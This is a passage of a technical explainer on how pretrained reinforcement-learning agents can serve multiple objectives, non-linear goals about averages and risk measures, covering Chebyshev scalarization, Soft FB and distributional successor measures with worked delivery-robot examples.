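This work rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. According to the hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that reward is also enough to produce intelligence. They wrote that one reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes their preference for a single reward over methods that use several objectives or a measure of risk.

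The axioms show that Silver and colleagues are right that a single reward can express weighted combinations of objectives. It can also express risk-averse utilities of the return if the reward can take the past into account, but not if it depends only on the latest step. For CVaR and non-linear goals about averages, no single reward gives the right ranking. The axioms don't settle whether such goals are reasonable, and someone who considers independence a requirement of rationality will see their exclusion as an advantage. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a single reward also implies that the user can compare any two outcomes and measure all values on one scale, and it recommends being open to other ways of describing goals.

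The alternatives to Markov rewards also cannot express some preferences. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds rankings that Markov rewards cannot express but linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the agent eventually reaches this state", can. But in a deterministic environment, this logic can only divide deterministic policies into two groups, so it cannot rank three of them. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare eleven ways of specifying goals and describe constraints, priorities and risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markov rewards. They do not include distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole distribution of returns, in this group, because an agent that then takes the mean has the same preferences as one that predicts only the mean.

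### Features, requests and policies

A pretrained agent can fail to take route B for different reasons, which need different remedies. One is that it has too few features. For example, its only features might be food and water, and the user might send a reward of 1 for route B. If the data contain each route equally often, regression gives weights of about (0.03, 0.03). Routes A and C then score 0.30 and route B scores 0.24, so the agent takes A or C instead of B.

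Adding a third feature, the smaller of the two totals on each route, solves the problem. The outcomes become (10, 0, 0), (4, 4, 4) and (0, 10, 0), and the weights (0, 0, 1) select route B. Whether the front has a dent therefore depends on the chosen features as well as the environment. With one feature for every combination of state and action, every deterministic policy that depends only on the state is best for some weights, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's recipe gives those weights. But the designer still has to choose the features in advance.

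Adding features to a reward model cannot make an inconsistent preference fit a single reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) considers three responses where pooled judgments favor the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each by two to one. Finer features let a reward model distinguish responses that it might not be able to tell apart with coarse ones, but no single reward fits all three comparisons.

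Even with perfect features, the agent may lack a suitable policy. Generalized policy improvement evaluates each action as if the agent will follow one of the stored policies afterward, so if route B began with two turns that no stored policy makes, the agent could miss it. A forward-backward agent has a much larger family of policies, but they can't respond to earlier deliveries unless the state includes the totals so far.

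A separate obstacle is that the user can send the agent only a reward. A village that cares about averages wants the fair coin toss, and a forward-backward agent with an exact successor measure could compute that policy's average deliveries. But every reward that makes the coin toss optimal makes routes A and C just as good. To express the village's preference, the user would have to send the utility function itself, and the agent would have to search its policies for the one with the highest utility.

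## Can a pretrained agent serve non-linear goals about averages?

If the village judges a policy by its average deliveries, an agent with successor features can evaluate the policy under any utility function, because a policy's successor features are its average totals. Finding the best policy is harder, because acting greedily maximizes only weighted sums of those totals.

With a few stored policies, the search is easy. If the agent draws one of them before each run, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its average outcome is a mix of theirs. The best probabilities solve

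maximize u(p₁ψ₁ + … + pₙψₙ), subject to pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1.

When u is concave, as the village's rule is, standard software can solve this problem quickly. With routes A and C stored, the solution is an equal mix of the two. Solving it would be enough if the agent had stored the whole convex coverage set, but with many objectives that set may be too large to find or store. Several methods look for the right policy without listing the set first.

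### Judging by the largest shortfall

Many of these methods use Chebyshev scalarization, which some papers spell "Tchebycheff". In the form used by Qiu and colleagues, the score of a policy is

T(π) = maxᵢ λᵢ (Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ(π)),

and lower scores are better. Vᵢ* is the highest average that any policy achieves on objective i, Vᵢ(π) is the average under policy π, and the weights λᵢ are positive and add up to one. The small positive number ι allows positive weights to select even the extreme outcomes, such as route A. Leaving it out, the ideal point for the delivery robot is (10, 10), and equal weights give these scores:

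| Policy | Average outcome | Shortfalls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | (10, 0) | 0 and 10 | 5 |
| Route B | (4, 4) | 6 and 6 | 3 |
| Route C | (0, 10) | 10 and 0 | 5 |
| Coin toss between A and C | (5, 5) | 5 and 5 | 2.5 |

A robot that must be deterministic takes route B, and one that may randomize tosses the coin. On the graph of food against water, outcomes with equal scores lie along the two sides of a right angle, whose corner can reach into a dent, instead of along a straight line.

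The user can select a particular Pareto-optimal outcome by setting each weight in inverse proportion to that outcome's shortfall on the objective, which makes all its weighted shortfalls equal. Any other outcome is worse on at least one objective, so its largest weighted shortfall is higher. In the inward-curving version of Deep Sea Treasure, for example, linear weights could not select the treasure of 6.78 with a time penalty of 7.46. This outcome falls short of the ideal point by 11.83 on treasure and 6.46 on time, so weights of about 0.35 on treasure and 0.65 on time select it.

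One weakness is that the score ignores everything except the largest shortfall. If a fourth route delivered (4, 6), it would tie with route B at a score of 3, although it delivers more water and just as much food. The smoothed version replaces the maximum with

κ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ (Vᵢ* + ι − Vᵢ(π)) / κ),

which approaches the maximum as κ shrinks but always gives the other shortfalls some influence. With κ = 1, the fourth route scores 3.31 and route B scores 3.69, so the tie disappears.

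### Exploring once for every preference

Qiu and colleagues' scheme separates exploration from planning in environments with finitely many states and actions, where every run lasts H steps. While exploring, the agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state at each step. It gives itself an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as one over the square root of that count, so it keeps going where it has the least data. It also records the rewards for every objective but doesn't use them to guide exploration.

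When a user supplies λ, the agent estimates the transitions and rewards from its records and then repeats two steps:

1. Increase the weight on each objective according to its current weighted shortfall, by multiplying it by exp(η × shortfall), and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
2. Find the best policy for the resulting weighted sum in the estimated environment.

After K rounds the planner has K policies, and it draws one of them at random before each run. For the delivery robot with equal λ, the first round might produce route A. Water then has the larger shortfall, so its weight rises and the second round produces route C. The weights are equal again, and the planner continues to alternate. Half of its policies take route A and half take route C, so the random draw is equivalent to the coin toss.

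The scheme needs random policies because each round of the procedure optimizes a weighted sum. The planner can therefore never find route B, even for a user who won't accept a random policy.

Qiu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the final score is within ε of the best possible one after about

H⁶ |S|² |A| / ε²

exploratory runs, leaving out constants and logarithms, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Planning takes about H²/ε² rounds per preference and no further exploration. Their alternative algorithm explores afresh for each preference and needs about m H⁴ |S|² |A| / ε² runs each time, where m is the number of objectives. By these bounds, exploring once pays off when there are more than about H²/m preferences, or 50 for two objectives and ten steps.

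The bounds are too large to be practical targets. With ten steps, 100 states and four actions, an error of 1 on returns that range from 0 to 10 requires about 40 billion runs. The scheme also assumes that the objectives are known in advance, because the agent has to record their rewards while exploring, although the preference among them can be chosen later.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study the village's own rule, which maximizes the smallest average. They turn it into a search over weights. Let L(w) be the highest expected return that any policy achieves for the weights w. The best achievable smallest average equals the lowest value of L:

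max over policies of minᵢ Vᵢ(π) = min over w of L(w).

They prove that L is convex and piecewise linear, so a simple descent finds its minimum. For the delivery robot, L(w) is the largest of 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Its minimum is at w = 0.5, where L is 5, the same value the coin toss achieves.

The right weights alone do not produce the coin toss, because routes A and C tie at w = 0.5 and a greedy agent takes only one of them. Park and colleagues solve this with the entropy bonus that Lu and colleagues used to round off the front. In White's one-state example, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the agent takes each of the first two actions with probability

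1 / (2 + exp(−1 / (2α))),

where α is the size of the bonus. This is 0.38 for α = 1 and 0.498 for α = 0.1. The bonus also helps the agent find the weights. The slope of L with the bonus included is the difference between the two averages, so moving downhill shifts weight towards whichever good is scarcer until the averages match. Park and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea that needs no model of the environment, and it outperformed their baselines on the worst objective. It learns for one goal at a time, so it is not zero-shot.

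### Non-linear goals inside PPO

Both methods leave the learner with an ordinary weighted sum and adjust the weights from outside. Putting the non-linear function inside the learner is harder, at least for proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used learning algorithms. PPO collects some runs and estimates the advantage A of each action, meaning how much better it was than the policy's average in that state. It then improves the policy by maximizing the average of

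min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one. With ε = 0.2, PPO has no incentive to raise the probability of a good action by more than 20% in one update. This limit keeps training stable.

Trials in 2026 tried four ways of adding a non-linear goal to PPO, and all of them made training worse:

- The first combined the PPO objectives L₁, …, L_d for the separate rewards as (1/τ) log Σᵢ exp(τ wᵢ Lᵢ). This amounts to weights that change with every small batch of data, and the clipping does not limit those changes. With a large τ, nearly all the weight can jump to one objective. With a small τ, the formula is almost linear and the benefit disappears. No value of τ worked across environments.
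- The second added a term to the advantage for the distance to a good outcome found earlier. This term is the same for every action in a state, so it carries no information about which action is better.
- The third weighted each objective by one over its margin above a worst-case value. If the true margin is 1 and the estimate is 0.1, the weight is ten times too large. Capping the weights made training more stable but lost the intended trade-off.
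- The fourth applied the non-linear formula only where the clipping was inactive. The weights then changed abruptly whenever an objective crossed the limit.

The common diagnosis is that the clipping range suits updates proportional to the advantage, and a non-linear function breaks that proportion. This is plausible, but the evidence is descriptive and includes no scores. The first formula also has a more basic problem, which is that the advantages of a policy's own actions average zero. Every Lᵢ therefore starts each update near zero, whatever the return on that objective, so weights based on Lᵢ respond to recent progress and cannot show which objective has the lowest average return.

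PPO is not incompatible with non-linear goals in general, since Jiang and colleagues' PCPL-PPO combines it with smoothed Chebyshev scalarization and outscored its rivals.

### Random policies for the forward-backward method

None of these methods lets a pretrained agent optimize a new utility function without more learning or planning. Bagatella and colleagues try to do this with Soft FB, a variant of the forward-backward method. Its objectives, called general utilities, have the form f(μ), where f can be any differentiable function of the occupancy measure μ. For ordinary rewards, f is a weighted sum. Other choices of f express goals such as visiting all states equally often or matching an expert's behavior.

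The standard forward-backward method can miss the best policy for a non-linear goal about averages because its policies are greedy. Bagatella and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, where the user wants both actions equally often. They measure success by the entropy of μ, which is log 2 for a policy that picks between the actions with equal probability and 0 for any deterministic policy. A forward-backward agent can satisfy all its training conditions with policies that each always take the same action, in which case every policy it has gets the lowest possible score. Greedy policies can in principle break ties at random, but the ones Bagatella and colleagues trained were nearly deterministic.

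In the delivery robot example, a forward-backward agent that can distinguish the routes has a task vector for each one, including route B. If it searched its policies using the village's rule for averages, it would choose route B, with a utility of 4. This is better than any weighting of food and water can achieve, but the coin toss, which is not among the agent's policies, has a utility of 5.

Soft FB keeps the product FᵀB for the successor measure and changes how the policies choose actions. Let E(s, a, z) be the expected discounted sum of the policy's future entropy, which is high if the policy will continue to act randomly. The new rule is

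π_z(a | s) ∝ exp(F(s, a, z)·z + E(s, a, z)).

The agent now takes better actions more often, but it still takes each action some of the time. For any reward r, the policy for z = Br maximizes the expected return plus the entropy bonus if training was exact.

This family contains a nearly optimal policy for every general utility. The proof has two steps. First, take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and use log π(a | s) as the reward. With the entropy bonus, the value of another policy π′ is then

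−E[Σₜ γᵗ KL(π′(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ))],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are equal. The value is never positive, and π itself achieves zero, so π is optimal for this reward and has a task vector.

Second, the best policy for f may give some actions zero probability. Mixing in a small share α of uniformly random actions produces a policy that has a task vector, and changes the occupancy measure by at most 2α/(1 − γ). Since f is continuous, its value changes only slightly. For example, the delivery robot could take routes A and C with probability 0.495 each and route B with probability 0.01. Its averages would be (4.99, 4.99), and the rewards that produce this policy are about −0.7 for routes A and C and −4.6 for route B.

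The proof only requires f to be continuous, so it also covers the village's rule, which is not differentiable where the two averages are equal. Hard constraints need more care, because even a small share of random actions could violate one.

The theorem shows that a good task vector exists but not how to find it. It also requires an exact successor measure, which takes infinitely many dimensions in a continuous world. The policies in the experiments are more limited still because, like those of Shu and colleagues, they draw each action from a normal distribution around one point. A robot with such a policy could not choose at random between steering left towards route A and right towards route C. Bagatella and colleagues note that the method also works with more flexible policies, but they did not test any.

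### Searching the task vectors

A nearly deterministic policy needs very large rewards to outweigh the entropy bonus, so task vectors could have any length. To make them easier to search, Bagatella and colleagues rescale them:

z′ = z / (‖z‖ + 1).

The length of z′ is always below 1. Dividing the whole exponent by ‖z‖ + 1 turns it into

F(s, a, z′)·z′ + (1 − ‖z′‖) E(s, a, z′),

where F and E now take the rescaled vector as input. At the center of the ball the policy is uniformly random, and towards the surface it becomes deterministic. Vectors of length 9 and 99 become vectors of length 0.9 and 0.99. During training, the agent practises on vectors from the whole ball, so it learns policies with every degree of randomness.

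A user then supplies f, and the agent searches by trial:

1. Draw 1,024 task vectors at random.
2. For each one, draw sample states and actions from an estimate of the policy's occupancy measure.
3. Compute f from the samples and keep the task vector with the highest value.

The agent does not act in the environment during this search, so the search relies entirely on the estimates. Bagatella and colleagues compare two ways of making them. The implicit model reuses the functions F and B. It draws states from the training data with probabilities proportional to F(s₀, a₀, z)·B(s), where s₀ and a₀ are the starting state and action, and then draws an action from the policy. The explicit model is a separate neural network that the designer trains alongside the agent. It uses flow matching to gradually transform random noise into samples of the states that a given policy will visit. It takes extra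 computation before deployment but usually gives better estimates.

A random search with 1,024 draws covers little of the space of 50-entry task vectors. If the draws are uniform by volume, only about five would have a length below 0.9, so the search would rarely try very random policies. Bagatella and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated search methods could help in higher dimensions.

### Results in a simple environment

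In their simplest test, the agent chooses a point on a plane, moves there and stays. They gave it seven goals, and the scores below are averages over three training runs, scaled so that 1 is about the best possible:

| Goal | FB, implicit | FB, flow | Soft FB, implicit | Soft FB, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Reach a target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
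| Imitate a deterministic expert | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Imitate a random expert | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Visit all states evenly | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Constrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Worst of two averages | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

The last two goals are closest to the village's problem. In the constrained task, the agent should land on the target as often as possible but less than 90% of the time. Always landing there breaks the rule, and the agent earns nothing if it never does. Only Soft FB with the flow model scored above zero, but its 95% interval is 0.65 ± 0.52. Two runs near the maximum and one complete failure would produce almost exactly these figures.

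When the goal is to maximize the worse of two averages, the agent should divide its time equally between the target and everywhere else. The standard method with the flow model did well, scoring 0.79. Its policies are still slightly noisy, so it may have aimed at the edge of the target, where about half its attempts would land inside. This goal needs only one cluster of actions, so it does not test whether the agent could choose between two distant clusters.

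The flow model matters as much as the new policies. Bagatella and colleagues measured the correlation between the policies' predicted and true rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. For Soft FB, the average correlation was 0.48 with the implicit model and 0.99 with the flow model. For the goal of visiting all states evenly, switching from the implicit model to the flow model raised it from 0.01 to 1.00. The agent already had suitable policies for this goal with the implicit model, but the model's predictions were almost no use for choosing among them.

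### Results on simulated robots

The larger tests use the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control tasks. Bagatella and colleagues trained agents for a two-legged walker, a running cheetah, a four-legged robot and a maze, with five training runs each. On ordinary rewards, where the user does not need Soft FB's added randomness, Soft FB still matched the standard method when the task vector was long enough, and slightly exceeded it on the four-legged robot.

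The results for non-linear goals are mixed. In each cell below, the first score is for the standard method and the second for Soft FB, both with the flow model:

| Environment | Entropy of states and actions | Entropy of states | Smaller of two average speeds | Constrained speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 9.86 / 18.01 | 12.56 / 13.97 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.23 / 0.17 |
| Cheetah | 11.68 / 17.83 | 11.74 / 13.63 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.14 / 0.23 |
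| Four-legged robot | 10.11 / 19.10 | 13.37 / 14.43 | 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.07 |
| Maze | 10.52 / 15.54 | 10.83 / 11.22 | 0.34 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.57 |

Soft FB does far better when the goal rewards varied actions, which random policies provide almost by definition. It also came much closer to matching an expert's joint distribution of states and actions. On the walker, the divergence from a noisy expert fell from 9.40 to 1.48. The advantage is smaller when only the states count.

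For the two speed goals, the margins of error overlap in every environment, so there is no clear gain. Bagatella and colleagues point out that deterministic policies may be good enough for these goals. A robot can move in both directions within one run, so it does not need to choose randomly between them. The constrained goal is for the robot to reach high forward speed while sometimes moving backwards, which a deterministic policy can also do.

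The search may also have missed better policies. On the four-legged robot, Soft FB with the flow model scored 0.08 for the smaller of two speeds, while a randomly chosen policy of the standard method scored 0.07. Soft FB scored 0.17 on the same goal with the implicit model, which suggests the flow model was inaccurate there. Because of a limited budget, Bagatella and colleagues trained the flow model for 3 million steps instead of the 8 million in the work they followed.

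A pretrained agent can serve some non-linear goals about averages without further training, but the clear successes so far involve either a very simple environment or goals that directly reward randomness. No one has yet tested a pretrained agent in a complex environment on a trade-off that deterministic policies are known to miss.

### Goals that depend on single runs

Even an exact successor measure and a perfect search would not help a user who judges each run on its own. As in the example of heads and tails, no function of the occupancy measure can separate policies that differ only in how much their results vary from run to run. For example, in the simple environment, an agent that scores well on the goal of visiting all states evenly moves to one random point and stays there for the rest of the run. Its visits are evenly spread over many runs, but each run explores almost nothing.

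Suppose the village robot makes two deliveries per run and returns to the same depot in between. Under one policy, it chooses route A or C by coin toss and takes that route for both deliveries. Under another, it chooses the first route by coin toss and takes the other route for the second delivery. Under both policies, the robot takes routes A and C equally often on each delivery, and its totals average (10, 10). But the smaller total is 0 in every run of the first policy and 10 in every run of the second. A general utility of the original states and actions must still score the two policies equally.

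Adding the running totals to the state would distinguish the two policies, but the designer would have to add them before pretraining, for every quantity that a later user might want to evaluate per run.

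## How can an agent predict the spread of outcomes before it knows the reward?

An agent can store more about each policy than its average outcome, instead of adding running totals to the state. A modest addition is how much the features vary between runs and whether they vary together.

### Storing how the features vary

Let Ψ be the discounted sum of the features in a single run. It differs from run to run, and its average is the vector of successor features ψ. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, also store its covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ contains the variance of each feature's total, and the other entries contain the covariances between pairs of features. For weights w, the return of a run is Ψ·w, and its variance is

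Var(Ψ·w) = wᵀΣw.

Σ does not depend on w, so the agent can learn it in advance, just as it learns ψ. Two of the delivery robot's policies show what the matrix adds. One is the coin toss between routes A and C, and the other is the unreliable version of route B, which delivers (8, 8) on half of its runs and nothing on the rest:

| Policy | ψ | Variance of food | Variance of water | Covariance | Variance of the return, w = (0.5, 0.5) |
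|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 25 | 25 | −25 | 0 |
| Unreliable B | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

With equal weights, every run of the coin toss returns 5, because extra food makes up for missing water. The unreliable route returns 8 or 0.

To score a policy for a cautious user, Gimelfarb and colleagues use the approximation to entropic utility for small β:

U_β(Ψ·w) ≈ ψ·w + (β/2) wᵀΣw.

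Once a user sends w and β, the agent can score every stored policy with simple arithmetic. With equal weights and β = −0.2, the reliable route B scores 4 and the unreliable one scores 2.4.

The agent learns Σ from the corrections it makes to its predictions. After each step, it can compare what it predicted with what it now expects:

δ = φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a).

The covariance then follows a recursion similar to the one for ψ:

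Σ(s, a) = E[δδᵀ + γ²Σ(s′, a′)].

This works well when the agent can store exact values in a table. With neural networks, any error in ψ makes δ differ from zero even where nothing is random, so the agent can treat this error as risk. Gimelfarb and colleagues add that estimating ψ and Σ from the same transitions biases the estimate of Σ.

Generalized policy improvement also provably keeps its guarantee for entropic utility. If the agent's estimates are within ε of the true utilities, the combined policy falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε for each remaining step. This ε includes the approximation error, which grows as the user becomes more cautious, so the guarantee weakens.

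An agent that stores cautious policies can still miss the best cautious route if it compares them by expected return. In one grid with two kinds of traps, the agent had learned optimal policies for a user with β = −0.1 in two tasks, one where both kinds carried a penalty of 20 and one where neither carried a penalty. In a new task, only the first kind was penalized. The agent found the best cautious route by joining parts of the two policies when it compared them by entropic utility, but not when it compared them by expected return.

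### Tests with traps and a robot arm

Gimelfarb and colleagues tested the method in a grid of four rooms, with exact tables for ψ and Σ. The agent collected three kinds of objects, whose rewards changed at random between 128 tasks. Some cells contained traps that occasionally went off, penalizing the agent and ending the run. With β = −2, the agent earned less total reward than one with ordinary successor features, because it skipped objects near the traps. But it triggered fewer traps per task as training went on, while the ordinary agent triggered slightly more.

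In the second test, a simulated robot arm trained on four targets and then had to reach eight others. The arm's movements were noisy, and areas around some targets, most of which the agent had never trained on, gave random penalties. The cautious agent received considerably fewer penalties on the new targets than the ordinary one, and it learned to hover near a dangerous target but outside its penalty area.

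For the arm, the agent used a neural network to predict a separate histogram for each feature's total, and took the mean and variance from those instead of learning Σ directly. This avoids estimating Σ on top of an imperfect ψ, but it ignores the covariances. Gimelfarb and colleagues found that the agent still detected the dangerous areas. Without the covariances, however, the delivery robot would estimate a variance of 12.5 instead of 0 for the coin toss and 8 instead of 16 for the unreliable route, so it would consider the coin toss riskier.

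### What the mean and variance miss

Even an exact Σ gives only an approximation to entropic utility. For the gamble that returns 11 or 0, with β = −0.2, the approximation is

5.5 − 0.1 · 30.25 = 2.475,

while the exact value is 2.94. With β = −0.5, the approximation falls to −2.06, which is below the worst possible return. The exact value is 1.38.

The mean and variance also cannot show whether the unusual runs are good or bad. Suppose one policy delivers 10 crates of food in nine runs out of ten and none in the tenth. Another delivers 8 crates in nine runs out of ten and 18 in the tenth:

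| Policy | Mean | Variance | Approximate utility, β = −0.2 | Exact utility, β = −0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, rarely 0 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.53 | 0 |
| 8, rarely 18 | 9 | 9 | 8.1 | 8.45 | 8 |

An agent that stores only ψ and Σ cannot distinguish these policies, but the difference matters to a village that judges each run. If the robot also delivers exactly 8 crates of water on every run, the smaller of the two totals averages 7.2 under the first policy and 8 under the second.

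Gimelfarb and colleagues acknowledge that CVaR would be difficult to add to their method because CVaR depends on percentiles. The agent could store more moments, such as the skewness, but no fixed number of moments would give every risk measure exactly, and the number of entries to store grows quickly. With 50 features, the covariance matrix Σ has 1,275 distinct entries, and the table of third moments has 22,100.

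### The occupancy of a single run

The distributional successor measure avoids choosing moments by keeping the whole distribution. Wiltzer and colleagues start from the ordinary successor measure and leave out the averaging over runs. For one run, the discounted share of time in state x is

m(x) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ 1[sₜ = x],

where 1[sₜ = x] is 1 if the agent is in state x at step t and 0 otherwise. The shares in a run add up to one, so m is itself a probability distribution over states. It also varies from run to run. The distributional successor measure is the probability distribution of m, which makes it a distribution over distributions. Its average is the ordinary successor measure.

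Wiltzer and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. The agent walks to the fork, then turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 and goes left with probability 1/3. To put numbers on the maze, let γ = 0.5 and suppose the agent spends one step at the start and one at the fork, then stays at the end it has chosen. There are three kinds of run:

| Run | Probability | Start | Fork | Back | Right | Left |
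|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns back | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes right | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Goes left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 1/12 |

The last row is the ordinary successor measure. It could also describe an agent that split its time among all three ends in every run. The distributional successor measure consists of the first three rows and their probabilities.

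### From any reward to a distribution of returns

When a user supplies a reward function r, the return of each run is

G = (1 / (1 − γ)) Σₓ m(x) r(x).

The same formula turns the successor measure into an expected return, except that here the occupancy of one run replaces the average occupancy. An agent that has learned the distribution of m can therefore compute the distribution of returns for a reward it has never seen. From that distribution it can compute the variance, the entropic utility, CVaR or any other risk measure.

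In the maze, suppose the user offers a reward of 12 per step at the right end, 6 at the left end and nothing elsewhere. A run that goes right returns 2 · ¼ · 12 = 6, one that goes left returns 3, and one that turns back returns 0. The mean is

0/6 + 6/2 + 3/3 = 4.

The worst half of the runs consists of all those that turn back and all those that go left, so

CVaR₀.₅ = (1/6 · 0 + 1/3 · 3) / (1/2) = 2.

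If the user then moves the reward of 12 from the right end to the back, the agent only has to repeat the arithmetic:

| Largest reward | Return if back | Return if right | Return if left | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Back | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The successor measure would also have given the means, but not the values in the last column.

### Several rewards in the same run

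A user with several objectives can apply a reward function for each one to the same m. Suppose that the first reward in the table counts food and the second counts water. The three kinds of run then return (0, 6), (6, 0) and (3, 3) in food and water. These pairs and their probabilities are the joint distribution of the two returns, from which the agent can compute the average of any utility:

E[u(G₁, G₂)] = ⅙ u(0, 6) + ½ u(6, 0) + ⅓ u(3, 3).

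Under the village's rule, the average of the smaller total is 1, since only the runs that go left provide both goods, while the smaller of the two averages is 2. Separate distributions for food and water would not be enough to find the correct value. An agent that had only those and treated the two totals as independent would estimate it at 1.5.

The single-run occupancies also distinguish the policy that goes up after heads from the one that goes up after tails, because they show which states the agent visits in the same run.

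### A recursion for whole distributions

The agent can learn the distributional successor measure one step at a time. A run that starts in state s has a share of 1 − γ there from its first step, and the rest of its occupancy comes from the run that continues in the next state s′:

m(· | s) = (1 − γ) 1ₛ + γ m(· | s′),

where 1ₛ has a share of 1 in state s and 0 elsewhere, and the two sides have the same distribution when s′ is random. In the maze, every run from the fork has a share of ½ at the fork and ½ at one of the ends. From the start, the agent halves those shares and adds ½ for the start itself, which gives the rows of the table.

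The distributional recursion keeps a separate occupancy for each possible next state, weighted by that state's probability, whereas the recursion for the ordinary successor measure averages over those states.

Wiltzer and colleagues prove that each update of all states reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. When the set of states is compact, repeated updates converge to the correct answer from any starting guess. With γ = 0.95, 90 updates leave less than 1% of the original error.

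The exact distribution of occupancies can be complicated even in a tiny environment. In one example, the agent jumps to one of three states with equal probability at every step, and γ = 0.5. The first step accounts for half of a run's occupancy, and the rest is distributed like the occupancy of a full run, scaled by half. On a triangle whose corners represent the three states, the possible occupancies form the Sierpiński triangle, a fractal made of three half-size copies of itself, so no finite list of outcomes can describe the distribution exactly.

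### Is the information already in the successor measure?

Wiltzer and colleagues also prove that the ordinary successor measure determines the distributional one. This may seem to contradict the example of heads and tails, but the proof uses the successor measure from every state, not just from the start. Let M be the matrix whose rows contain these measures, and P the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy. For a finite environment, M = (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹, and so

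P = (1/γ)(I − (1 − γ)M⁻¹).

Once the agent has P, it can simulate runs and observe their spread. In the example, the successor measure from heads would show directly whether the agent goes up or down next. The result requires a policy that depends only on the state, so it does not cover the version in which the agent reaches a shared junction and remembers how the coin landed.

Recovering P from M and then simulating long runs is rarely practical. In a large environment the agent has only an approximation of M, and inverting it magnifies the errors, by up to about 80 times when γ = 0.95. A short vector of successor features does not contain enough information to recover P. Simulating long runs then adds a new error at each step. Learning the distribution of occupancies directly avoids both problems.

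### The δ-model

Wiltzer and colleagues store an approximation in what they call a δ-model. For each starting state, it contains a fixed number of equally likely occupancies, called atoms. Each atom is a generative model, a neural network that turns random noise into sample states. In the T-shaped maze, six atoms would give an exact answer, with one for turning back, three for going right and two for going left. With four atoms, the probabilities could only be multiples of a quarter.

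Once the reward is known, the agent draws sample states from each atom, averages their rewards and divides by 1 − γ. This gives one estimated return per atom, and together these estimates approximate the full distribution of returns.

Training has to compare two sets of atoms, each of which is a distribution over states. Wiltzer and colleagues do this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that needs only samples. It relies on a kernel κ, a function that gives a high value to two similar items:

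MMD²(p, q) = E[κ(X, X′)] + E[κ(Y, Y′)] − 2E[κ(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent samples from p, and Y and Y′ are independent samples from q. If p and q are the same, the terms cancel. With a suitable kernel, they cancel only in that case.

The method applies this distance at two levels. At the lower level, a kernel on states gives the MMD between two atoms θ and θ′. At the upper level, this distance defines a kernel on atoms:

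k(θ, θ′) = 1 / √(1 + MMD²(θ, θ′)/σ²).

It equals 1 for identical atoms and approaches 0 as they move apart. The agent then uses k to compute the MMD between its current atoms θ₁, …, θₘ and a set of target atoms θ̄₁, …, θ̄ₘ. Leaving out a term that does not depend on the current atoms, the loss is

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ [k(θᵢ, θⱼ) − 2k(θᵢ, θ̄ⱼ)].

The second term pulls the current atoms towards the targets. The first term is large when the current atoms are similar, so minimizing it pushes them apart. Without the first term, the atoms could all converge to the same average occupancy, and the agent would not learn the spread.

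The targets come from the recursion. After a transition from s to s′, a sample from target atom i is s with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample from the agent's own atom i at s′. With γ = 0.95, 95% of the samples therefore come from the agent's own predictions, which are poor early in training. Wiltzer and colleagues reduce this share by following the run for n steps before using a prediction:

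m(· | s₀) = (1 − γ)(1ₛ₀ + γ1ₛ₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹1ₛₙ₋₁) + γⁿ m(· | sₙ).

With n = 5, the share falls to 77%. In tests with n from 1 to 10, accuracy improved up to about n = 5, and larger values had no clear benefit.

The kernels also have to change during training. A kernel that distinguishes widely spaced atoms at first may treat them all as identical when they move closer together. The method therefore resets σ² at each update to the median squared distance between atoms. It also passes states through a second neural network before comparing them, and trains that network to maximize the differences between current and target atoms. The network is invertible, so it cannot erase a difference by mapping two states to the same point. On a simulated pendulum, this nearly halved the error in the predicted return distributions.

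### Tests on a windy grid and a pendulum

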